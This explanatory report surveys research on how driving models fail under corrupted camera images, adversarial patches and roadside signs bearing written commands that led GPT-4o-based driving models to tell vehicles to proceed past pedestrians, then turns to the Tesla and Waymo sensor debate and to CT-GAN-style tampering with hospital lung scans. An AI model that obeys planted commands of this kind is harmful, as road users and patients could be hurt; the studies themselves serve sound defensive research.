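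Suppose another driver is following one second behind at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first at a relative speed of 9 metres per second (20 mph). With a two-second gap, both cars stop safely. A justified emergency stop could cause the same crash, but the braking might save a pedestrian.

A car can also stop needlessly when its sensors are working correctly. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary objects in carefully chosen places can make a planner brake or take a detour when the car could safely continue. Better tracking would not prevent this, because the objects are real and the error is in the planning rules.

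## Are end-to-end and vision-language driving models more exposed?

Vision-language driving models have at least one extra weakness, because a stranger can redirect them with a written sign. End-to-end models can also fail badly when dirt, glare, noise or a deliberate attack corrupts their camera images. But none of the studies described here tests a modular system and an end-to-end model on the same corrupted input, so it isn't clear which design fails more often.

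### What the missing stages did

In a modular system, engineers can put a check between any two stages. For example, a check can reject a detected pedestrian who appears to jump five metres between frames. An end-to-end model may have no intermediate result to check, so a corrupted image can change the planned path without first causing a visible error.

However, separate stages also discard information. Suppose fog reduces a detector's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.4, and the system drops every detection below 0.5. The planner then receives no information about the pedestrian. Joint training could teach an end-to-end model to slow down for weak evidence of a pedestrian, because no threshold removes that evidence first. Whether the model learns this depends on its training data.

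Input history can also partly replace a tracker. Many end-to-end models take several recent frames as input, so a pedestrian who disappears from the newest image may still be in the older ones. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) describes a planner built around such history. When its images were blank, its average error on nuScenes recordings rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres, and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%. That collision rate is surprisingly low for a car without working cameras. The open-loop test probably overstates how well the planner performs without them, since a car's current speed and direction already predict much of its path over the next few seconds.

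### Dirt over the hazard

Mud, low sun and oncoming headlights usually spoil only part of an image. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) tested how much the location of the spoiled part matters. Their benchmark, HIDE, uses 691 moments from nuScenes in which a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist was close to the path the human driver took. The median distance to this hazard was 18.8 metres. They placed a patch of simulated dirt or glare over the hazard, then moved the same patch to the far side of the image at the same height. Comparing the two separates the effect of hiding the hazard from the effect of a worse image.

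They tested three VLA models. The main one, AutoVLA, takes four frames from each of three front cameras and plans five seconds ahead. A plan counted as a collision if it overlapped a road user's recorded position at the same moment.

| Camera images given to AutoVLA | Plans with a collision |
|---|---|
| Clean | 16.1% |
| Dirt over the hazard | 20.9% |
| Same dirt elsewhere | 16.9% |
| Moderate glare over the hazard | 19.9% |
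| Same glare elsewhere | 15.7% |
| Severe glare over the hazard, all four frames | 20.9% |
| Severe glare over the hazard, newest frame only | 16.6% |
| Fog | 20.2% |
| Rain | 16.6% |

In 39 scenes, AutoVLA planned a collision only when dirt covered the hazard. In 36 of these, its planned path was longer than the one it planned from clean images, whereas a careful driver who lost sight of part of the road would slow down. The average increase across all 39 scenes was 5.4 metres.

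The second model, Qwen-Drive, slowed down when dirt covered the hazard. Its five-second path was 1.1 metres shorter, and its collision rate did not rise significantly from 2.4%. The third model, Impromptu-VLA, drove slightly farther when dirt hid the hazard. It had no collisions under any condition, but it plans only three seconds ahead and was tested on just 134 scenes.

In real night recordings, Qwen-Drive was still cautious, planning a shorter path when dirt covered the hazard than when the dirt was elsewhere, but its collision rate was 9 percentage points higher. Simulated fog raised its collision rate by 8.7 points in the main test, but this result may not be reliable, because the rate on 599 other scenes was 5.2% with or without fog.

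The results for severe glare show the value of input history. When glare affected only the newest frame, AutoVLA's collision rate was almost the same as with clean images, but the share of plans that came within 2 metres of the hazard's recorded position still rose from 10.9% to 14.4%. AutoVLA's four frames also span only 1.5 seconds, so mud that stays on the lens soon affects all of them.

### Why AutoVLA collides so often with clean images

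With clean images, AutoVLA's plans led to collisions in 16% of ordinary scenes, which is too high a rate for a usable car. In nearly all of these collisions, AutoVLA planned to go farther than the human driver had gone, usually into a stationary car ahead. The first contact came a median of 4.5 seconds into the plan. Within the first three seconds, the collision rate was only 0.6%, and dirt over the hazard added 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

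A real car would replace its plan many times during those 4.5 seconds. It might brake as it got closer, or repeat the mistake in every new plan because the dirt was still there. HIDE is an open-loop test, so it cannot show which would happen.

The cars in these scenes were also moving slowly, at a median of 1.9 metres per second (4 mph), and 36% were stationary or nearly so. Guo and Song's breakdown by speed implies that these cars account for 20 of the 33 net extra collisions when dirt covered the hazard. The benchmark therefore largely tests whether a waiting car would set off too early, which is dangerous at a crossing but is a different failure from not braking at 30 mph.

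### Filling the gap with an older picture

Guo and Song also propose a repair called temporal reference fill (TRF), which requires no retraining. It compares each new image block by block with the last clean one and flags blocks that have turned white or lost their texture. TRF then fills the flagged blocks from the last clean image, or substitutes that whole image if more than a quarter of the new one is flagged.

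On 600 scenes with dirt over the hazard, TRF reduced AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0%, about the same rate as with clean images. Sharpening the contrast or filling the gap from the surrounding pixels had no significant effect, because neither can recover a pedestrian who isn't in the current image. Using the whole older image whenever the detector flagged anything worked as well as TRF, with a collision rate of 15.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having an older image at all.

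Fog may leave no recent clean picture, so a later version of TRF tries to remove the haze from the current one instead. The researchers finalized its design before testing it on the 599 other scenes. When dirt obscured the hazard, this version reduced AutoVLA's collision rate from 25.6% to 21.5% and Qwen-Drive's from 13.4% to 7.3%.

The older picture in these tests was taken two seconds before the current one. At the typical speed in HIDE, the car moves less than 4 metres in that time. At 30 mph it moves 27 metres, and a pedestrian who stepped out during those two seconds would not appear in the older picture. If mud stays on the lens, the last clean picture keeps getting older. The tests did not cover this, because each scene involved only one plan.

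### Explanations that change with the image

The explanations that some VLA models write seem able to replace the lost intermediate results. If an explanation mentions the car ahead, an engineer might reasonably infer that the model has taken that car into account. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested how stable such explanations are in Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters, by adding noise, fog or a change in brightness to the images from 1,996 recorded drives.

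Corrupting the images seemed to make the path only slightly less accurate. With clean images, its average distance from the human driver's path was 2.00 metres. The heaviest noise raised this by 0.30 metres, and dense fog by 0.09 metres. But the heaviest noise changed 52.7% of the explanations. In one case, an instruction to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead became an instruction to keep driving because nothing needed attention. The explanations expressed no more doubt than they did with clean images.

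The researchers counted an explanation as changed if any word differed, but 98.9% of the changed explanations had a different action word or referred to a different object.

Across all eight kinds of corruption, changed explanations went with much larger changes in the path. The paper reports a deviation of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it did not, a ratio of 5.3. It is easy to misread these distances. Alpamayo R1's path has 64 points, one every tenth of a second, and the paper defines the deviation as the norm of the difference between two whole paths:

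D = √(Σ ‖Δpₜ‖²),

where Δpₜ is the shift at point t. If every point moves by the same distance s, then D = √64 × s = 8s. A deviation of 21.8 metres therefore corresponds to a typical shift of 2.7 metres per point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre.

These figures cannot be average shifts per point. In the paper's other results, the clean and corrupted paths are each about 2 metres from the driver's path on average, so they can be at most about 4.1 metres apart on average. The mean deviation over all corrupted inputs is about 10.2 metres.

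The difference affects the paper's main safety warning. Under the heaviest noise, 70.6% of paths had a deviation above 5 metres, which the researchers call enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. Over 64 points, a deviation of 5 metres corresponds to a typical shift of 0.6 metres at each point, or about 1.1 metres at the end of the path if the shift grows steadily. That could put a car over a lane marking, but not several lanes away, and some of the shift may be forwards or backwards instead of sideways.

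Dividing both distances by 8 leaves the ratio of 5.3 unchanged. Plans can also shift by more than the 0.30-metre rise in average error. If the clean plan is 2 metres ahead of the driver's position and the corrupted plan is 2 metres behind it, both have the same error but are 4 metres apart.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link between explanation and path is only a correlation. A difficult scene could make both unstable. When they stopped the model from writing explanations, its average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, but it rose by a similar amount with clean images, so explanations do not seem to offer special protection against corruption. Their tests were also open-loop. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the text input of Alpamayo models in both open-loop and closed-loop tests and found only a weak correlation between changes in explanation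 and changes in path.

### Making a planner choose the wrong path

Some end-to-end planners use a network to score a fixed list of possible paths, then pick the path with the highest score. Suppose a safe path scores 0.52 and a path into the car ahead scores 0.50. A small change in the image could reverse their order, and the planner would abruptly switch to the path into the car ahead.

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) built an attack called DERAIL to exploit this. It calculates a change to the image that pushes the planner towards driving too far forward, leaving the road or braking abruptly. They tested it on four planners, none of which checks the chosen path afterwards. In the digital version, the attacker changes each pixel of the front camera's image by at most 3% of the brightness range. In the patch version, software adds what looks like a printed pattern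 to another vehicle in the image.

| Planner | Collision rate, digital attack | Collision rate, patch |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense already score each path for collision risk, but this did not prevent the attack. Their collision scores come from the same corrupted image features as the rest of the plan, so the check and the plan can fail together. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding an independent check on the chosen path, which would be a better safeguard.

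The digital results apply to an attacker who knows the model completely and can alter the camera feed. Calculating each change also took one to two seconds on the researchers' graphics card, too slow for live video. The patch is more realistic because it stays the same from scene to scene, but it was much less effective. A random pattern of the same kind raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate only to 2.2%, so most of the increase to 13.6% came from the calculated design.

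The study's attack success rates are much less informative. On one recorded drive, a random pattern had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug while the collision rate stayed at 16.7%. The NAVSIM benchmark is also non-reactive, so other road users do not respond to the car's plan.

### A closed-loop test with corrupted cameras

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran two end-to-end models, TransFuser and InterFuser, on a 1,130-metre route in the driving simulator CARLA and let the corrupted plans control the car. The attacks corrupted the cameras but not the LiDAR or other sensors. One attack blurred the images to imitate the effect of sound on an image stabiliser.

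The test's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. TransFuser scored 100 without an attack and 0.13 when every frame was blurred. When one frame in eleven was blurred, about two a second, it scored 36. A car that completed the route but hit two vehicles would also score 36 (100 × 0.6 × 0.6).

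Clean LiDAR data therefore did not make up for blurred images. The trackers in *What Would Trojans Do?* performed much better under camera errors, but they relied mainly on LiDAR.

InterFuser's controller applies safety rules to the model's output. With one frame in eleven blurred, InterFuser scored 70, equivalent to running one red light. The researchers credit the controller for the smaller loss, but InterFuser scored only 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. With every frame blurred, it scored 1.5, so the controller gave little protection against a continuous attack.

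The other results are less consistent. Severe electromagnetic interference in one frame out of four left TransFuser's score at 100, while the same interference in one frame out of eleven reduced it to 21.6. InterFuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. The tests used only one route, so a chance difference in when a pedestrian crossed could explain results like these. A low score also doesn't always mean a crash. When severe interference affected every frame, TransFuser scored 0.26 without committing any offences, because it travelled only about 3 metres along the route.

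### Posters that change a model's advice

An attacker can also put a calculated pattern on a roadside advertisement. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack in the CARLA simulator on three vision-language driving models: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. A pattern on a bus shelter was meant to make the models recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and one on a billboard was meant to make them recommend turning into a concrete barrier. The attacker could submit images and read the answers but had no access to the models' internals.

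The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack. The longest run of dangerous recommendations averaged six to eight frames. The frames were half a second apart, so these runs lasted at least three seconds on average, too long for a filter that only removes brief errors.

Under attack, LeapVAD sometimes described the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating. Its description included the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames, and it recommended accelerating in 68.4%. Because these figures total 116.6%, it must have done both in at least 16.6% of frames. Checking only whether the description included the pedestrian would have missed the unsafe recommendations in those frames.

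The same team's *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that patterns made for one of these models kept 73% to 91% of their effect on the others, so an attacker may not need to know which model a car uses. Both studies measure the models' recommendations, which a separate braking system might still override.

### Signs with written commands

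Ordinary words can also mislead driving models. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested driving models with signs bearing commands such as "proceed". The wording alone was not always enough. In one example, a "proceed" sign failed in some colours but in others made the model drive on while pedestrians were crossing. They therefore searched for effective combinations of words, colours and positions. Their attacker can query the model and knows its written instructions, but not its internals.

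The first test used DriveLM, a system that answers a series of questions about the road before choosing an action. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, the signs produced the attacker's chosen command in 81.8% of the images used to design them. On new images, the rate was 81.9% with a sign and 2.1% without. The attack was much weaker with InternVL, a smaller open model, where the rate was 51.3% with a sign and 33.1% without.

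The researchers then tested printed signs with a small robotic vehicle while another one blocked its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the vehicle to proceed in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the vehicle in front and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. In one response, GPT-4o warned of a possible collision but still told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with one on the vehicle in front and 42.1% with one beside the route.

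These rates measure commands rather than collisions. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from 2024, and the study did not test models trained to resist such signs. Even so, a conventional sign detector is not vulnerable to this attack in the same way, because it sorts signs into a fixed set of types that does not include "proceed onward". An attacker can still make it report a false stop sign, as Ma and colleagues did, but cannot give it a new command in plain language.

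A driving model needs to judge whether a sign has authority and whether obeying it would be safe. Ignoring all text would not be a good solution, because drivers have to follow some written instructions, such as temporary diversion signs at roadworks.

### The comparison nobody has made

The closest to a broad comparison is RoboDriveBench, a benchmark presented in *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025). It applies six kinds of sensor corruption, including fog, snow and motion blur, to nuScenes recordings. Five more tests corrupt the model's text input, for example with missing words or malicious commands. Liao and colleagues report that vision-language models were more robust to most kinds of sensor corruption than UniAD and VAD, two driving models without a language component. But the vision-language models were vulnerable to corruption of their text input, which UniAD and VAD do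 not have.

This does not show whether end-to-end models are more exposed than modular systems, because UniAD and VAD are also end-to-end. Two of the benchmark's measures divide a model's results on corrupted data by its results on clean data. On these measures, a model whose collision rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3% looks less robust than one whose rate rises from 2% to 4%, even though it has far fewer collisions.

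Closed-loop benchmarks are starting to appear. According to Guo and Song, Bench2Drive-Robust (2026) tests driving models with failed camera streams, errors in the car's estimate of its own motion, and delayed controls. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested five end-to-end models on ten simulated routes with heavy image noise. Letting the models adjust themselves during the drive improved all five driving scores. However, where the researchers tried several settings, they reported the best-scoring one, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

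Training can make a large difference without a change in design. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a driving model failed 11 of 12 runs with a wet road, mud, sun or raindrops, but completed all 12 after fine-tuning. If a modular system and an end-to-end model were trained on different amounts of bad weather, comparing them might mostly measure the difference in training data.

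A fair test would run modular and end-to-end designs on the same simulated routes, with the same sensors, corruption and braking limits, and similar training data. The three models in HIDE use only cameras, while Apollo and Autoware, the source of much of the evidence on modular systems, can also use LiDAR. If Autoware stopped for a pedestrian whom AutoVLA missed, the reason might be LiDAR rather than Autoware's separate stages. Guo and Song plan to extend HIDE to modular planners and closed-loop simulation.

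## Are cars safer with several kinds of sensor or with cameras alone?

A car with several kinds of sensor is more likely to detect a hazard when glare or fog blinds its cameras. No one has proven that this reduces crashes overall, because the public crash data don't include comparisons between otherwise similar cars. The best evidence against relying on cameras alone is a US investigation into nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility. But cars with LiDAR have also hit gates and driven into floodwater.

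### What Tesla and Waymo argue

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek (2026). CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Shares A Bit More Detail About Tesla FSD's Pure Vision* (2021) quotes chief executive Elon Musk's explanation: "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He answered that vision is much more precise, so Tesla should concentrate on it instead of on sensor fusion.

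In August 2025 Musk extended the argument to LiDAR, writing that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" (Electrek, 2025). The original reason does not apply to LiDAR, because LiDAR measures distance more precisely than a camera can.

In a talk quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026), Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, argued instead that the cameras already capture enough information and that the difficulty is extracting it: "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem." If he is right, a company should put its effort into one well-trained network.

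Research on sensor fusion partly supports Tesla's camera-only approach. In systems that rely mainly on LiDAR, an attacker who corrupts the LiDAR can override a camera that is working properly. A camera-only car is immune to that attack, but it has no other kind of sensor to correct a camera fooled by a printed pattern.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that a camera-only system improves quickly at first but stops improving before it is safe enough to drive without a human. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* quotes him as saying that the sensors are "not backups to each other" and that together they give a far better view than any one of them. He also said the sensors protect against physical problems such as a leaf covering a camera.

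Waymo has elsewhere called LiDAR and radar "the necessary redundancy", which is slightly different from saying that sensors complement each other. Complementary sensors improve the car's view while they all work, but they are full backups only if the car can still drive safely after losing one, which is Mobileye's aim.

At a 2025 conference, Waymo showed a video of a robotaxi avoiding a pedestrian its cameras had not detected, Fortune reported. This is a real example of one sensor compensating for another, but Waymo chose the video, and it doesn't show how often this happens.

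Cost is part of the dispute too. Dolgov said that each of Waymo's six generations of hardware had been much cheaper than the last, so today's LiDAR prices are a poor reason to rule it out. Uber's self-driving partners all use LiDAR, radar and cameras. Stocktwits quotes Uber's head, Dara Khosrowshahi, as saying that superhuman safety with cameras alone will be "very difficult" in the near term but may be possible eventually.

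### What a car can do when its sensors disagree

Musk's question has several possible answers, and each has a drawback. Suppose a car drives a million short stretches of road, and a pedestrian is in its lane on 1,000 of them. The camera misses 5% of these pedestrians in clear conditions and 50% in glare, while the LiDAR misses 2% in both. Each sensor also falsely detects a pedestrian on 100 of the empty stretches. The results below assume that the two sensors' errors are independent.

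| Rule | Pedestrians missed, clear | Pedestrians missed, glare | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the camera | 50 | 500 | 100 |
| Believe the LiDAR | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Brake if either reports an object | 1 | 10 | 200 |
| Brake only if both do | 69 | 510 | almost none |

These rates are invented, but the trade-off between missed pedestrians and needless stops holds for a wide range of values. Removing the LiDAR ends the disagreement, but the car then always has the rates in the first row. Tesla is betting that better software can lower those rates, which is plausible in clear conditions. In strong glare, however, software cannot recover details that the camera never recorded.

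A car can also choose a safe action without deciding which sensor is right. Suppose only the LiDAR reports a pedestrian. In clear conditions, this happens 49 times when a pedestrian is there and about 100 times when no one is, so the chance that the pedestrian is real is 33%. If hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever that chance exceeds about 1%, so it should brake here.

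In glare, the same disagreement involves a real pedestrian 490 times and a phantom about 100 times, so the chance that the pedestrian is real rises to 83%. How much the car should trust the camera therefore depends on whether the camera's image is clear at the time, and the car needs a way to check this.

Slowing down is a compromise that gives the sensors more time to agree. The car in the earlier braking example travels at 15 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If its sensors first disagree about an object 40 metres ahead, it can continue at full speed for 1.1 seconds before it must brake hard. If it immediately starts slowing at a gentle 2 m/s², it has 2.1 seconds, and the extra second provides about ten more frames in which the sensors may come to agree. If the object turns out to be a phantom, the car has slowed by only about 4 metres per second.

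Slowing down gives the car more time, but this doesn't help if the sensors keep disagreeing, as they would with mud on a lens. The car must then use another rule. Slowing down can also be the wrong response to a hazard that the car has detected. In April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop in such cases, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

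Needless stops are also a problem, but regulators seem to tolerate some of them. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that in July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low.

Few modern systems use a rule as simple as those in the table, though Autoware's overlap check comes close. When a neural network has learned to merge the sensor streams, engineers may have to test it to find out how it handles disagreements between sensors.

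### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. FSD steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it. In March 2026 the agency moved the inquiry to a more advanced stage covering about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, which caused one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

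The investigation concerns the software that is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react cannot brake before impact if the alert comes only one second ahead. NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

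Priyadershi and Frtunikj worried about this kind of silent failure. The Tesla crashes suggest that it happens on real roads, although the human driver also failed to prevent each crash.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had the update. Tesla has also announced a feature called direct photon counting, which it said in April 2025 eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

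In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 sets of questions. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) demands everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes, though it is suggestive.

NHTSA also asked how far FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also asked what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made FSD miss more real hazards, which is the trade-off in the table.

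NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including the one about "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026.

Nine crashes are few for 3.2 million vehicles, but the true number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from consistently identifying every crash, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more incidents. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three further deadly crashes in which Tesla's driving software was reportedly engaged, and question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records.

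### Failures in cars with LiDAR

NHTSA investigated Waymo from May 2024 to July 2025 after its robotaxis hit gates, chains and parked vehicles. The agency counted 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) quotes NHTSA as saying that some of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects".

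LiDAR can miss a thin chain that hangs between two scan layers. Layers 0.2 degrees apart are about 7 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres. A camera might detect the chain, but the system would have to act on the camera's detection alone. Waymo recalled its driving software in May 2025 after 16 collisions, none causing injuries, with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the cars detected or responded to the barriers, without separating the two.

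*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's latest problem, eleven incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles.

Musk claimed in 2025 that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because their sensors conflicted. Waymo started highway trips a few months later, using cars with five LiDARs, six radars and 29 cameras, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk once said Waymo's robotaxis can't drive on highways*. The 2026 suspension does not show that he was right, because neither California's stated reason nor Waymo's account of the incidents mentions conflicting sensors.

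The flooded road case supports Elluswamy's point that sensors are only part of the problem, since the car detected the water and still drove on. The closed lanes may be a similar case. However, none of these Waymo recalls concerns cameras blinded by glare, fog or dust, the conditions in which extra sensors should help most.

### Why crash rates do not settle the matter

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Tesla executives have called FSD ten times safer than a human. Neither figure isolates the effect of the sensors.

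Weather alone can make one fleet look less safe than another when they are equally safe. Suppose two fleets each have one crash per million miles in clear conditions and ten per million in fog. If the first drives 1% of its miles in fog and the second drives 5%, their overall rates are 1.09 and 1.45 crashes per million miles, so the second fleet's rate is 33% higher. Waymo chooses where and when its cars operate, and after the flood it stopped them from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Tesla's customers can use FSD on far more roads.

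Supervision biases the comparison the other way, in Tesla's favor, because Tesla drivers can correct the software's errors and a Waymo robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to do so. If Tesla drivers catch nine out of ten dangerous errors, their crash rate is a tenth of what it would be with the software alone.

Companies also count crashes differently. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complain that Tesla compares its airbag crashes with a broader national category of all crashes in which a vehicle was towed. They add that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the software was active within the five seconds before it, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Tesla's figures therefore leave out a crash if the driver took control ten seconds earlier.

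The federal crash reports alone are not enough to calculate crash rates, because NHTSA does not require companies to include the number of vehicles or the miles they drove. The agency has now asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. With that data, it would be possible to calculate a crash rate for FSD, but not a rate for driving in fog or glare.

### A comparison that could settle it

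A fair test would compare two versions of the driving software on one fleet of cars with cameras, radar and LiDAR. One version would use all the sensors and the other only the cameras. Researchers would train each version separately, with similar data and effort. Switching off the LiDAR in Waymo's current software would be unfair, because Waymo trained that software to rely on it. Researchers would then test both versions in the same closed-loop scenes, in clear weather, glare, fog and dust and with attacks on each sensor, and count needless stops as well as collisions.

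Confirming the result through road driving would take a long time. Suppose extra sensors halve the rate of serious crashes in poor visibility, from one per million miles to one per two million. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 45 million miles of driving in poor visibility from each version of the car. If one mile in 50 has poor visibility, each version would have to drive more than two billion miles in total.

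Tesla may already have data for a smaller comparison, between cameras with radar and cameras alone. NHTSA has asked for any tests in poor visibility that the company ran before or after it dropped radar in 2021, and for comparisons between versions of the system. Such tests could show what radar contributed if Tesla did not change the software at the same time, but they would reveal little about LiDAR.

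## Can a medical scan be altered without radiologists noticing?

Someone who gets into a hospital's imaging system can alter a scan well enough to deceive radiologists. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues added false tumours to lung scans, and three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings. Newer image generators take less skill to use, and warning radiologists about fakes helps only partly. But there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone maliciously altering a patient's scan, and many people with a motive have easier options.

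### Where an image can change

Hospital devices exchange scans as DICOM files, which contain an image and details such as the patient's name, date of birth and scanner settings. Mirsky and colleagues explain how an attacker could change a scan on the scanner's computer, on the hospital network, in the archive or on the radiologist's computer. Files also arrive from outside the hospital, for example on a disc brought by the patient or as an upload to an internet-connected archive.

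The point of attack determines who sees the false image. If an attacker changes a scan before it reaches the archive, the archive never receives a correct copy. Malicious software in one radiologist's viewing program could leave the archive untouched, so a colleague who opened the scan elsewhere would see the original. An attacker who controls the archive could also change the patient's older scans, which a radiologist might use for comparison.

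With one hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested an attack through its network. They waited one night until cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the network. When they scanned a medical dummy, their device intercepted the images. The scanner sent the images twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that should have encrypted them but did not.

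### Why scans often travel unprotected

DICOM has supported encrypted connections since 1999, but its designers assumed that hospital networks would be isolated from the internet, according to TrendAI's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*. Many hospitals still relied on that assumption in 2019. A supplier of archive software with more than 2,000 installations told Mirsky and colleagues that its hospitals did not encrypt DICOM traffic because it was "not common practice". Some older equipment could not encrypt it.

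Hospitals are slow to replace such systems. In 2013, most still used a 1978 edition of the standard disease codes, according to *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018). DICOM files can hold a digital signature, which would reveal later changes. Some archive software offers signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use them.

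In November and December 2025, TrendAI identified 3,627 DICOM servers, which archive medical scans, that anyone could reach over the internet. Only five used the network port reserved for encrypted DICOM, though others may encrypt data on a different port. More than 99% accepted connections without checking the name of the system they were supposed to be talking to. AuntMinnie's *Unprotected DICOM servers remain a security risk* had already reported nearly 2,800 unprotected servers in 2016, more than 800 of them fully open to outside computers.

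These counts show that many archives are poorly protected, but not that strangers can replace scans on all of them. TrendAI, which sells security products, used data from an internet scanning service and did not try to enter the servers. The counts also provide little evidence about traffic inside hospitals. The 2019 test and the supplier's statement are still the most direct evidence on that.

### Adding and removing lung tumours

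Mirsky and colleagues altered scans with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks its centre. One network, the generator, fills the blank to match the surrounding tissue. The other classifies cubes as filled or original, and training uses those classifications to adjust the generator until its results look real.

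The researchers trained one generator on lung nodules 10 to 16 millimetres across, so it fills the gap with something that looks like a tumour. They trained another on nodules smaller than 3 millimetres, which are usually harmless, so it replaces a tumour with nearly normal tissue. The software then adds grain to hide any blurring and pastes the cube back. Pasting in a tumour from another patient is simpler but did not work. One radiologist spotted all ten pasted tumours, because they cut across airways or had the wrong grain, but also mistook three of ten real tumours for fakes.

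In the main test, three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience each read 80 scans. The researchers had added tumours to 30 scans, removed them from 30 and left 20 unaltered, but did not tell the radiologists that any were false. The radiologists made the right diagnosis in 59 of 60 readings of the unaltered scans. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. The paper gives the success rate for removal as 94% and 95.8% in different places, but its detailed results come to 90% when counted by patient. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise where a tumour had been.

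The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, five of each kind. The attack still succeeded on 60% of scans with added tumours and 87% with tumours removed, or 70% and 90% according to the paper's results section. With only 15 readings of each kind, one reading changes the rate by nearly seven percentage points. The warning helped more with added tumours. The radiologists correctly identified only 2 of 30 removals, and suspected a removal at 5 of 23 places where nothing had changed.

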